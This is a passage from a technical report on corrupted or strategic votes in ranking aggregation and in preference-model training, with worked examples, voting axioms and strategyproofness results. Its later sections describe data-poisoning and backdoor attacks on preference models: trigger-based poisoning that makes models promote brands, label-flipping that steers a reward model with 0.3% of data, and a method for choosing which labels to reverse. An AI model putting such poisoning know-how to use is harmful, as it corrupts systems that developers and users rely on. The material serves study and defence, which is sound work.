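The method needs about (*m*/ε)² votes, times a logarithmic factor, where *m* is the number of candidates and ε is the fraction of votes that are corrupted. If 5% are corrupted, it needs at least 40,000 votes for ten candidates and four million for a hundred.

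The theorem also limits what colluding voters can achieve. If *c* of *n* voters collude and *c* is at most *n*/10, they can add an error of order (*c*/*n*)·log(*n*/*c*)/(1−φ) to the unavoidable sampling error. A coalition much larger than √*n* could almost certainly choose the winner of an evenly divided election, but it has little effect here if it is a small share of the voters. Liu and Moitra add that each liar's influence shrinks as the electorate grows, which matters if lying takes effort. But the guarantee limits the error across the whole ranking and doesn't specifically protect first place. The colluders may only want to swap the top two candidates, which is an error of just √2.

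### Breakdown points and median ranks

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can push it arbitrarily far from its original value. A single extreme value can do this to an average, but moving a median that far requires corrupting half the data.

In the seven-voter example, candidate *a* has ranks 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, with a median of 1 and an average of 1.43, while *b* has an average of 1.57. When a supporter of *b* moves *a* to last place, *a*'s ranks become 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4. Its average rises to 1.71, so *b* wins under Borda, but its median stays at 1. The median would still be 1 if all three of *b*'s supporters did the same. It becomes 2 if one of *a*'s own supporters swaps *a* and *b*, because *a* then no longer has a majority of first places. Some preference learning methods take the median of several reward estimates to limit the effect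 of a few corrupted ones.

The distance between two rankings of a fixed list is bounded, so a single breakdown point is not very informative. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) uses a breakdown function instead. For each distance δ, it gives the smallest fraction of votes that must change to move the result by at least δ. Unlike the margin of victory, it takes the whole ranking into account.

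For the seven voters, one corrupted vote can change the Kemeny ranking by one pair, but changing it by two or more pairs takes four corrupted votes, because with three, the other four voters still decide every pair except *a* and *b*. Under Borda, two corrupted votes can reverse two pairs. If two of *a*'s supporters submit *d≻b≻a≻c*, the scores become 17 for *b*, 14 for *a*, 6 for *d* and 5 for *c*.

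Goibert and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the breakdown function of the Kemeny ranking. The upper bound comes from a simple attack that replaces votes for the Kemeny ranking with its reverse. In one example with four candidates, corrupting less than 5% of the votes reverses more than half of the pairs. A tiny change can reverse the whole result if the votes are spread almost evenly over all rankings, but a large one is needed if nearly everyone submits the same ranking. Between these extremes, voters may agree on everything except the order of two neighbours, as the seven voters do. Reversing that pair then takes few corrupted votes, while changing anything else takes many. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews that lift a product just above its closest competitors.

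### Turning close contests into ties

If the order of nearly tied candidates is the fragile part of a ranking, one repair is to rank those candidates as equal. Goibert and colleagues start with the Kemeny ranking and merge candidates into a group of equals when every pairwise majority within the group is within a threshold θ of one half.

The order of merging matters because being nearly tied is not transitive. In one example, the ranking is *A≻B≻C≻D*, and 52% prefer *B* to *C*, 51% prefer *C* to *D*, and 70% prefer *B* to *D*. A threshold of 52% allows merging *B* with *C* or *C* with *D*, but not all three. A method that merges the closest candidates first starts with *C* and *D*, so it never produces a ranking that ties only *B* and *C*. The Downward Merge algorithm starts with the most different candidates that the threshold allows, together with any between them. Depending on the threshold,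 it can tie only *B* and *C* or only *C* and *D*.

They tested merging on distributions over rankings of four candidates. When the votes were concentrated on a few neighbouring rankings, or came from randomly chosen Plackett–Luce models (which extend the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings), merging made the result much harder to change and barely increased its average distance to the votes. Merging made no difference when voters were nearly unanimous or nearly random. A threshold of 0.5 merges all the candidates, so the result cannot be corrupted, but it is useless because it ranks no candidate above another.

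Part of the gain comes from how Goibert and colleagues measure damage. They count an attack that only turns a tie into a strict order as no change. For the seven voters, θ = 0.1 ties *a* with *b*, ahead of *c* and *d*. If two of *a*'s supporters then swap the pair, *b* leads by 5 to 2 and the tie becomes *b≻a*, but the measured damage is zero. The change would matter to someone who must choose a single winner. Goibert and colleagues also define a symmetric measure that counts broken ties.

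### Trimming outlying votes

Another repair keeps the strict order and drops suspicious votes. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues, 2022) defines the depth of a ranking as the largest possible distance between two rankings minus its average distance to all the votes. Depth is therefore high near the centre of the votes and low for outliers.

With four candidates, the largest Kendall tau distance is 6. After a supporter of *b* submits *b≻c≻d≻a*, the depths are 5.3 for *a≻b≻c≻d*, 5.1 for *b≻a≻c≻d* and 3.7 for the corrupted ballot. If we drop every vote with a depth below 5 and apply Borda to the other six, *a* wins by 16 points to 14. This undoes the corruption, but it also removes one vote for *b*. Trimming is less effective when the corrupted ballot is closer to the voter's honest one. It cannot undo the other attack, in which a supporter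 of *a* swaps *a* and *b*, because that ballot is identical to three honest ones.

Goibert and colleagues prove that trimmed Borda has a higher breakdown point than ordinary Borda, as long as the trimming threshold is below the average depth of honest votes. In their proof, the adversary adds votes instead of replacing them.

They also tested a version that removes the shallowest votes until the head-to-head majorities contain no cycle, then takes the Kemeny ranking. The test used 10,000 honest votes on 12 candidates with φ = 0.9 and 2,000 corrupted votes scattered around the opposite ranking with φ = 0.4. Only about 53% of the honest votes put two candidates adjacent in the true ranking in the right order, and the corrupted votes lowered this to 49% overall, enough to reverse the majority. Trimming removed mainly corrupted votes, which were easy to spot because they were near the opposite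 ranking and similar to one another, and the result was much more accurate. Goibert and colleagues also scrambled a quarter of the votes in a set of real rankings of dot clouds. The scrambled votes did not stand out clearly, but trimming still recovered the correct order.

### Removing voters from pairwise data

People often compare two items at a time instead of submitting a full ranking. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) assumes a Bradley–Terry model, in which each item has a positive weight *w* and honest voters prefer item *i* to item *j* with probability *w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ+*w*ⱼ). The other voters are Byzantine, a computer science term meaning that they may behave in any way and coordinate with one another. They also know the true weights, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm.

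Rank-Centrality, a common method for such data, uses a random walk that moves from item to item and tends to go to the ones people preferred. It scores each item by the share of time the walk spends there. Datar and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of Byzantine voters can ruin the scores by always choosing the worse item. The error is then of the same order as that of a method that ignores the votes, and adding more items and votes does not help.

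The algorithm removes some voters before running Rank-Centrality. For each item, a group of voters compares it with the same set of other items (say, 20), so each voter gives 20 answers. The algorithm assigns a plus or minus sign to each of the 20 comparisons, adds up every voter's signed answers, and marks the voters whose totals are far from the median. If it marks more voters than chance should produce when everyone is honest, it removes the marked voters. It repeats this for every pattern of signs, since colluders who favour the item in some comparisons and harm it in others might have an ordinary total under most patterns. Byzantine voters who answer much like honest ones stay in, but they can do little damage.

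This works as long as the share of Byzantine voters is below half by a fixed margin. At half or more, no method can work for all weights, because the Byzantine voters can answer as honest voters would under different weights, and nothing in the data shows which half is honest.

The method requires a lot of computation and data. Twenty comparisons per item mean about a million sign patterns, though a faster version splits the comparisons into smaller batches. If a quarter of the voters are Byzantine, the theorem applies only with at least 1,440 voters per pair. With that many voters and equal weights for all items, its bound on the relative error is about 290, and an error of 1 is already useless. So the theorem shows how the error shrinks as the data grow, but gives no useful guarantee at this size. The method also needs many people to judge the same items, whereas in the basic procedure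 for training preference models only one person judges each prompt.

### Kemeny in contamination tests

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) study networks where nobody counts the votes centrally. Each participant holds a ranking and repeatedly averages its data with a neighbour's. They also compare four methods on votes collected in one place. In each of 100 trials, they drew 100 votes on eight candidates from a Mallows model with φ = 0.5 and replaced 30% of them. The table gives the average number of pairs, out of 28, that each method put in the wrong order.

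| Method | 30% random rankings | 30% rankings favouring the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Median rank | 1.04 | 1.26 |

Le Caillec and colleagues conclude that Kemeny is the most robust, followed by Copeland. The gap between those two is far smaller than chance variation over 100 trials, unlike their lead over Borda. Borda can catch up with little computation. Repeatedly swapping neighbours in its ranking whenever a majority prefers the lower one reduces its total distance to the votes to that of the Kemeny ranking.

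The median did worst, although it protected *a* in the seven-voter example. One likely reason is that median ranks are mostly whole numbers, so neighbouring candidates often tie and an arbitrary rule has to break the tie.

The attack in the last column was probably milder than the paper's text implies. According to the text, every corrupted voter submits the exact reverse of the true ranking, but according to the note to the results, they draw votes from a Mallows model centred on the reverse. With exact reversals, only 47% of voters would put two neighbours in the right order, and Kemeny should then get several pairs wrong. If the corrupted votes are as noisy as the honest ones, the figure is 57%, and in a sample of 100 votes chance alone would reverse an average of about 0.55 pairs out of the seven neighbouring pairs, which is consistent with the reported 0.58. An adversary who chose which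 votes to replace could do more damage, since replacing 17% is enough to hide the order of any two neighbours at this value of φ.

Exact reversals do appear in a test that compares only Borda and Copeland on a simulated network of 3,000 participants, with seven candidates, φ = 0.6 and between 1% and 45% of the votes corrupted. Early in the exchange of messages, Copeland's ranking changed at lower levels of corruption than Borda's, but later Copeland's errors were smaller.

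### Can one vote ruin the Kemeny ranking?

These results seem to conflict with Liu and Moitra, who write that a single outlying vote can usually corrupt the maximum-likelihood estimate badly. In a Mallows model that estimate is the Kemeny ranking, which had an average of about half a pair in the wrong order when 30 of 100 votes were corrupted.

Near ties explain part of the difference. Suppose 51 voters submit one ranking and 50 submit its reverse. If one of the 51 switches sides, the Kemeny ranking reverses completely, however many candidates there are. Changing one vote shifts each head-to-head margin by at most 2, so if the majorities form no cycle and every margin is at least 3, no single vote can change the Kemeny ranking.

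Near ties become more common as φ approaches 1. With 100 honest voters and φ = 0.5, the expected margin between neighbours is 33 votes. With φ = 0.9 it is 5, less than the typical chance variation of 10, so one vote will often matter. More candidates also mean more pairs that might be close. At φ = 0.5, the probability that one vote could reverse some neighbouring pair is below 1% with eight candidates, but about one half with a thousand. Even then the damage is usually limited to one pair, so "badly" seems too strong for a Mallows model with reasonable agreement. Liu and Moitra note that simple majority votes recover the order when 1−φ is large compared with ε. They designed their estimator for voters who agree much less.

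Their theorem also does not apply to the test, because it covers at most 10% corruption and needs far more than 100 votes. Le Caillec and colleagues did not include the estimator in their comparison.

When voters agree only weakly and there are many candidates, Kemeny's errors can add up. For example, if φ = 0.99 and 5% of voters submit the exact reverse of the true ranking, the Mallows formula implies that the majority is wrong about every pair up to about 15 places apart, anywhere in the ranking. The total error therefore grows with the number of candidates, which Liu and Moitra's bound rules out for their method. Borda recovers the true ranking in this case, given enough votes, because the reversed ballots pull every candidate's average rank towards the middle without changing the order.

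Kemeny does better than Borda against a different attack, in which the same 5% only move one candidate from the middle to last place. That candidate drops about 15 places under Kemeny, whatever the length of the ranking. Under Borda it drops about 25 places if there are 1,000 candidates and 250 if there are 10,000. Kemeny's lead in the 2026 test therefore holds for the kind of corruption and level of agreement tested there, and a different attack could put Borda ahead.

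## What theory says about preference models trained on corrupted rankings

If annotators (the people who judge the responses) compare every pair of responses equally often, and a preference model can give each response its own score, the fitted scores put the responses in Borda order. An annotator who can change the Borda order by lying can then change the model's order in the same way.

### From rankings to scores

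A ranking of *m* responses contains *m*(*m*−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. The ballot *a≻b≻c≻d* gives six: *a* beats *b*, *c* and *d*; *b* beats *c* and *d*; and *c* beats *d*. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response *i* a score θᵢ and assumes that an annotator prefers *i* to *j* with probability σ(θᵢ−θⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

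To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. A response that lost every comparison would get a score of minus infinity, so suppose the fit also includes a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. If annotators compare every pair *n* times and response *i* wins *w*ᵢ comparisons in total, the best scores satisfy one equation for each response:

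*w*ᵢ − *n*·Σⱼ σ(θᵢ−θⱼ) = λθᵢ

The sum covers all the other responses, so *n* times the sum is the number of wins the model predicts for *i*. With a very small penalty, predicted and actual wins are almost equal.

Suppose *i* has a higher score than *k*. The model then predicts more wins for *i*, because *i* is more likely than *k* to beat any third response and more likely than not to beat *k*. The term λθᵢ is also larger than λθₖ, so *i* must have more actual wins than *k*. Responses with equal scores have equal wins, so the scores rank the responses by wins. With full rankings, this is the Borda order, because a response's Borda score is its total of head-to-head votes.

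Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the same result for unlimited data with randomly chosen comparison pairs. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results.

### Two reversed comparisons out of 42

The seven voters in the earlier example supply 42 comparisons. When one supporter of *b* submits *b≻c≻d≻a* instead of *b≻a≻c≻d*, she reverses two of them, *a* against *c* and *a* against *d*, and leaves *a* against *b* unchanged.

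| | Honest rankings | One corrupted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wins of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 18, 17, 7, 0 | 16, 17, 8, 1 |
| Direct comparisons of *a* and *b* | 4 to 3 | 4 to 3 |
| Predicted share of people who prefer *a* to *b* | 57% | 44% |

The predictions in the last row assume a very small penalty. Before the corruption, the model's prediction of 57% matches the four-sevenths share in the direct comparisons. Afterwards, the model predicts that most people prefer *b*, although the annotators still chose *a* by 4 to 3.

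The model gives each response only one score, so it cannot represent a response that beats *b* but sometimes loses to weaker rivals. Since *b* beat *c* and *d* every time, *a*'s two losses to them are strong evidence that *a* deserves a lower score. The false comparisons would be easy to notice in this small dataset because nobody else put *c* or *d* above *a*, but in a large dataset with ordinary disagreement, they would look like many honest ones.

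### When the link to Borda fails

The derivation holds only if all pairs are compared equally often. Suppose each of the seven annotators compares *a* with *b* three times and every other pair once, and answers the same way each time. The direct comparisons now favour *a* by 12 to 9. This margin outweighs the two false comparisons, so *a* keeps the higher score even though *b* still has more Borda points.

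Someone who decides which pairs people compare may change the result without adding any false answers. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by 2 to 1, all three get the same score when each pair is compared equally often. Extra comparisons between *a* and *b*, with the same 2 to 1 split, put *a* on top.

The derivation also assumes that each response has its own score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, such as length or tone, that many responses share. Suppose 100 annotators each judge a different prompt, choosing between a plain response and one that is more confident but otherwise equivalent. If 52 choose the plain response, a model that scores responses only on this difference gives plain responses the higher score. If three of those 52 are corrupted and switch their votes, the count becomes 49 to 51, and the model scores the confident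 response higher on all 100 prompts and on new ones, even though the corrupted annotators judged only three prompts.

### Disagreement that the model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the standard she used to judge. The term also fits corruption, because the input does not show which annotators were bribed.

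Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, while a few users need the information badly. Comparisons record which response someone prefers but not how much, so the model learns to leave out information about the grants. A method that averaged how much users actually benefit would include it.

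Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of responses that an annotator likes less than this one, averaged over annotators. This limits how far one dishonest annotator can move the score. With 100 annotators who all judge the same responses, moving a response from the top of one ballot to the bottom lowers its average percentile by at most one point. By contrast, one annotator can move an average of reported benefits by any amount unless the reports are bounded. But the Borda count also gives no extra weight to a sincere annotator who has a great deal at stake.

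Random error harms preference models less than targeted lies do, as in elections. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's value, then under mild conditions the model still ranks responses by average value. An attacker who lowers one response violates that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

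They suggest predicting a range of scores for each response, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on a public dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The rate was 13.4% for a version of the new model that rated each response by the bottom 1% of its range. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

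Such a model could help developers find responses on which corrupted annotators disagree with everyone else. But judging responses by the bottom 1% may also let a small group veto them. If slightly more than 1% of annotators always reject a certain kind of response, they could lower the score used to judge it. The experiments did not test for this.

### Voting axioms and linear reward models

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study how shared features affect the voting rule even when everyone is honest. In their model, each response has a list of known features and its score is a weighted sum of them, so only some rankings are possible. For instance, if *y* is exactly halfway between *x* and *z* on every feature, no choice of weights can put *y* first.

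The axiom of Pareto optimality requires that if everybody prefers *x* to *y*, the result ranks *x* above *y*. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, that ranking is the result. Borda satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. A linear model fitted by Bradley–Terry satisfies neither axiom, and neither do linear models fitted with a wide family of other convex loss functions.

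Their proof uses three responses and a near copy of each. With numbers filled in, the responses have these features:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a′* | 2, 1.9 | 1, 1 |
| *b*, *b′* | 1, 0.9 | 1, 1 |
| *c*, *c′* | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0.05 |

Two thirds of the annotators give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4. The other third give the first a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0. Everyone prefers *c′* to *c*, the majority because its second feature is slightly higher and the minority because its first is slightly lower.

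Fitting a single pair of weights to all the comparisons gives roughly 0.4 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. These weights score *c* above *c′*, although every annotator prefers *c′*. The fit depends mainly on the large differences between the *a*, *b* and *c* groups, and misordering *c* and *c′* barely worsens it because they are almost identical. The model also breaks the second axiom, because some pair of weights would produce the majority's ranking but the model returns a different one.

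Noothigattu and co-authors found earlier that Bradley–Terry can rank one option above another that most annotators prefer to it, but their result depended on annotators comparing some pairs more often than others. Ge and colleagues show that this also happens when annotators compare every pair equally often.

One possible repair is to fit the weights only to the majority's choice on each pair. This satisfies the second axiom but not the first, and Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority also fails the first. They therefore propose a version of Copeland. It fills first place with the response that has the highest Copeland score among those that some choice of weights can put first, then fills each later place in the same way. At each step it allows only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms and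 runs in polynomial time.

In the seven-voter example, if the features allow every ranking, this rule returns *a≻b≻c≻d* with or without the corrupted ballot. But a single corrupted annotator can break a unanimous preference, which removes a constraint and may change the result. Ge and colleagues do not analyse corruption. They present the work as theory and do not claim that the rule would train better models.

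*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) makes this work more practical with an algorithm that also accepts incomplete rankings and majority cycles. The algorithm violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model does. That does not make it harder to corrupt, because an algorithm that follows every majority also follows majorities an attacker created by corrupting voters.

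### How one annotator can gain by lying

Ge and colleagues take the rankings as given, but *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator wants the trained system to suit her own tastes and will lie if that helps. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and she labels a fixed set of comparisons. She lies by labelling them as if her weights were different.

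Two recent methods for handling diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. Pessimistic Social Welfare estimates a separate reward function for each annotator and chooses the behaviour with the highest total reward under cautious estimates. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the behaviour that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

The counterexample for the first method has two annotators and two responses. Response *x* has features (½, ½) and response *y* has (¾, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature, and the other annotator cares only about the second feature.

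| | Reward of *x* | Reward of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator, honest | ½ | ¾ |
| Second annotator | ½ | 0 |
| Honest total | 1 | ¾ |
| First annotator, pretending to dislike the second feature | 0 | ¾ |
| Total with the lie | ½ | ¾ |

The method chooses *x* if both annotators are honest and *y* if the first one lies, so lying raises her real reward from ½ to ¾. Nearly the same example shows that an annotator can also gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF.

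A second example shows how much damage one liar can do to Pessimistic Social Welfare. Suppose there are eleven annotators, and no weight may exceed 10. Ten of them give the first feature a weight of 1, and response *x* has almost one unit of it, so *x* is worth about 10 in total. The eleventh cares only about the second feature. Response *y* has 0.01 units of that feature and almost one unit of a third feature that nobody values. The eleventh annotator falsely claims a weight of 10 on the third feature. The feature amounts are set so that this lie makes *y* appear very slightly better than *x*, and the method chooses *y*. The real total value of the chosen response falls from about 10 to 0.01.

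Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Their example depends on letting her claim a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. If each of the ten also had a weight of 10, *x* would be worth about 100 and the same lie would fail. The proof also sums the annotators' rewards, while the paper's definition averages them. Averaging does not change which response the method chooses or the proportion of reward lost, but it divides the absolute loss by the number of annotators.

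The result does not apply directly to the usual procedure, which pools all the comparisons and fits one model. In that procedure, an annotator can only choose one response or the other and cannot claim a weight of 10.

### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, in general, a training method cannot be strategyproof, meaning that annotators gain nothing by lying, without giving up much reward. They show this by turning any training method into a voting rule in which each response is a candidate. A strategyproof method gives a strategyproof rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either follow a single annotator or have at most two responses that can ever win.

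A method that follows a single annotator can lose most of the possible reward. Suppose her favourite response is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while another is worth nearly 1 to her and 1 to everyone else. With *k* annotators, the method chooses the first response, worth about 1 in total, over the second, worth about *k*. Restricting the choice to two responses fails when everyone dislikes both, and Gibbard's later theorem shows that choosing by lottery does not help either. In the worst case, therefore, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the possible reward.

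This is a worst case over all possible preferences. To avoid it, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. This assumption is strong, since longer answers, for example, usually also contain more detail.

The method estimates each annotator's weights from her own comparisons, along with a range of other weights that fit her answers almost as well. For each feature, it takes the median weight across annotators. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that the ranges allow.

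If the method had the exact reported weights, no annotator could gain by lying. Suppose an annotator wants more of a feature but the median weight is negative, so the system provides as little as possible. Her weight is already above the median, so reporting a larger one changes nothing, and reporting a negative one could only lower the median. If the median is positive, she already has what she wants. This is the median voter argument from the section on voting rules, applied to one feature at a time.

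With estimated weights, small errors can change the sign of a median, and a lie may sometimes pay. With probability at least 1−δ, the gain is at most a constant times

κ·√((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*)

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per annotator. The factor κ is larger when her comparisons reveal less about the behaviours the system might choose. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain.

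Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the system falls short of the highest average reward. The bound has one term that shrinks like √(*d*/*k*) as annotators are added and another that grows like *k*√(*d*/*n*), so with more annotators, each must supply more data to keep the second term small. Ignoring constants, with *k* = 100 annotators and *d* = 10 features, the second term drops below 1 only after each annotator has supplied *n* = 100,000 comparisons.

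The first part relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. That is true when preferences are spread symmetrically, but the proof does not work in general. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 and the median is −1, no matter how many annotators there are. The median method would then remove a feature that is beneficial on average. The few students who need the grant information are an example.

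Like other strategyproof rules, the median does not protect against bribery. If 61 of 101 annotators have a positive weight on some feature and the other 40 have a negative one, a briber can make the median negative by corrupting 11 of the 61.

### When pooled labels amount to a strategyproof vote

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the usual procedure of pooling everyone's comparisons. They also assume linear rewards and the same mix of questions in use as in training. Each question is a choice between two responses, and the system picks each response with the probability that the fitted model predicts.

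Under these assumptions, the system has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, draws one of the annotators who labelled it and picks the response she would choose. If every annotator always chooses the response she prefers, this lottery is strategyproof on each question separately, meaning that no other vote could serve an annotator better than voting for the response she prefers, which raises its chance of being picked. If each annotator supplies the same share of labels on every question, the lottery is a random dictatorship, meaning that one annotator, drawn at random, decides.

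This result and the link to Borda, under which a voter can gain by lying, apply to different uses of the scores. In the seven-voter example, the lie takes two wins from *a*, gives one each to *c* and *d*, and leaves *b* with 17. A system that picks one response from each random pair according to the predicted probabilities will choose *b* as often as before, but will more often choose *c* or *d* where it would have chosen *a*. The liar likes *c* and *d* less than *a*, so the lie hurts her. But if developers always use the response with the highest score, the lie changes that response from *a* to *b*, and she gains. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards high-scoring responses, so the Borda result probably applies better when that push is strong.

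Even the lottery is strategyproof only when annotators are perfectly consistent. Suppose an annotator would honestly pick her preferred response 60% of the time because the two responses are close. She gains by picking it every time, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always helps. This lie is mild because she never has to choose a response she likes less. They also show that the departure from a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as annotators become more consistent on their closest questions.

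Random dictatorship can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems. The welfare loss in these datasets was limited, and it was smaller where people agreed more.

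### When an attacker corrupts a fraction of the comparisons

Some researchers ignore motive and let an adversary corrupt a fixed fraction ε of the comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite three such papers. Mandal and co-authors let the adversary change both the labels and the features of the compared items, while Bukharin and co-authors and Cheng and co-authors let it only reverse labels.

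An adversary can hide a close preference in the Bradley–Terry model, just as in the Mallows model. If 55% of people prefer *x* to *y*, reversing 5% of all comparisons between them produces an even split. A 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. If an adversary can corrupt 5% of the comparisons for each pair, no method can reliably order responses whose scores differ by less than 0.2.

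The limit is much worse if the adversary can choose where to use the 5%. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and only 500 of them compare a response that recommends a certain product with one that doesn't. An adversary who controls 300 of those 500 labels, or 0.3% of the data, can decide what the model learns about the product. A guarantee stated in terms of ε therefore also requires that the data cover every relevant feature well, or that the adversary cannot concentrate the corruption. The method of Datar and colleagues avoids this problem, but it needs many people to judge the same items.

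The lottery described by Wojtowicz and colleagues suggests a more reassuring bound. If corrupted annotators supply a share ε of the labels on every question, they change average welfare no more than if they had decided that share of the answers. This bound applies to a system that picks answers at random in proportion to predicted preferences. If developers use only the highest-scoring response, a tiny change in the scores can still change which response is used.

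### Lotteries that follow the majorities

Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback by Munos and co-authors, keeps the comparisons but changes the training objective. The aim is a way of responding that people would prefer to any alternative at least half the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this method, like reward modelling, has a natural analogue in social choice. The equivalent in voting theory is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the candidates that no other set beats on average in head-to-head votes.

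If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the seven-voter example, the lottery chooses *a* both before and after *b*'s supporter lies, so it resists the attack that works on a Borda-like reward model. But if one of *a*'s supporters swaps *a* and *b*, the lottery switches entirely to *b*.

When a vote is close, one voter can change the result sharply even if the rule outputs probabilities. If three voters submit *a≻b≻c*, *b≻c≻a* and *c≻a≻b*, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a chance of one third. If the first voter then swaps *a* and *b*, *b* beats both rivals and its chance rises from one third to one. Maximal lotteries are also not strategyproof, by Gibbard's theorem, because they are not mixtures of the simple rules that the theorem allows.

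### Which hardness results carry over

Integer programming makes it easy to plan an attack on a single prompt, as it does for any vote on few candidates. If only one annotator judges the prompt, the attacker doesn't need to search for a plan.

Planning an attack on many prompts at once can still be hard, even with two responses each. This result doesn't appear in any of the preference-learning papers discussed here, but it follows from the exact cover puzzle that Yang and colleagues used, with prompts in place of the election's rival candidates. Suppose there are 3*k* prompts, and on each of them three annotators chose *x* and two chose *y*. Each annotator who chose *x* at all did so on exactly three prompts. The briber can corrupt *k* annotators and wants *y* to win on every prompt. Each prompt needs one label changed from *x* to *y*, and *k* annotators have at most 3*k* such labels to change,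 so the briber must find *k* annotators such that exactly one of them chose *x* on each prompt.

This gives little protection in practice, because an attacker seldom needs to win on every prompt. The greedy method described for the Condorcet rule here means repeatedly corrupting the annotator who would overturn the most remaining prompts. After corrupting *k* annotators, it has overturned at least 63% as many prompts as the best choice of *k* annotators would.

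*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats Dai and Fleisig's point that voting theory assumes a fixed list of separate candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of related possible outputs and changes as developers collect data. A proof about rankings of a fixed list therefore may not apply to an attacker who wants to change how a model treats a whole class of responses.

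At least for linear models, an attacker can easily work out roughly which labels to reverse. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a formula for how the fitted weights change when one comparison counts slightly more. They use it to study who gains and who loses from each annotator's labels. An attacker could use it to estimate the effect of reversing each label, then reverse the most useful ones. The estimate becomes less accurate as she changes more labels, though she can refit the model and recalculate after each batch. She needs the features and most of the other annotators' comparisons, which an outsider would rarely have.

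## Experiments that corrupt the training data of preference models

Researchers have tested how much corruption a preference model can withstand by altering a known share of its training comparisons. In the most successful attacks, altering a few per cent of the comparisons or less made a model favour one response or misbehave on certain prompts, but hardly changed its behaviour elsewhere. The same attacks had almost no effect on some other models, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

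### The main experiments

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 open language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on corrupted comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself, without a separate reward model, so that the preferred response in each comparison becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Both of their attacks use a trigger, a piece of text in the prompt that sets off the unwanted behaviour. For the first, they rewrote preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, so that the responses mentioned a brand or a political subject. For the second, they swapped preferred and rejected responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored on four qualities, to make the model worse at one of those qualities. As a control, they trained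 each model in the same way on uncorrupted data, and this report calls the resulting models clean models.

The attacker in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses no trigger and can only reverse labels. The reward model is trained to judge which of two responses is less harmful. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reverses labels in HH-RLHF, first at random and then on selected pairs.

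| Study | Model | Dataset | Share corrupted | Change | Aim | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF-30k | 0.3% | chosen labels reversed | promote or demote one response | 100% success, accuracy almost unchanged | clean reward model |
| Wu and colleagues | language model trained with the reward model | PKU-SafeRLHF-30k | 1%, 3%, 5% | chosen labels reversed | promote one response | 93%, 93.5%, 99% success | below 1% without the attack |
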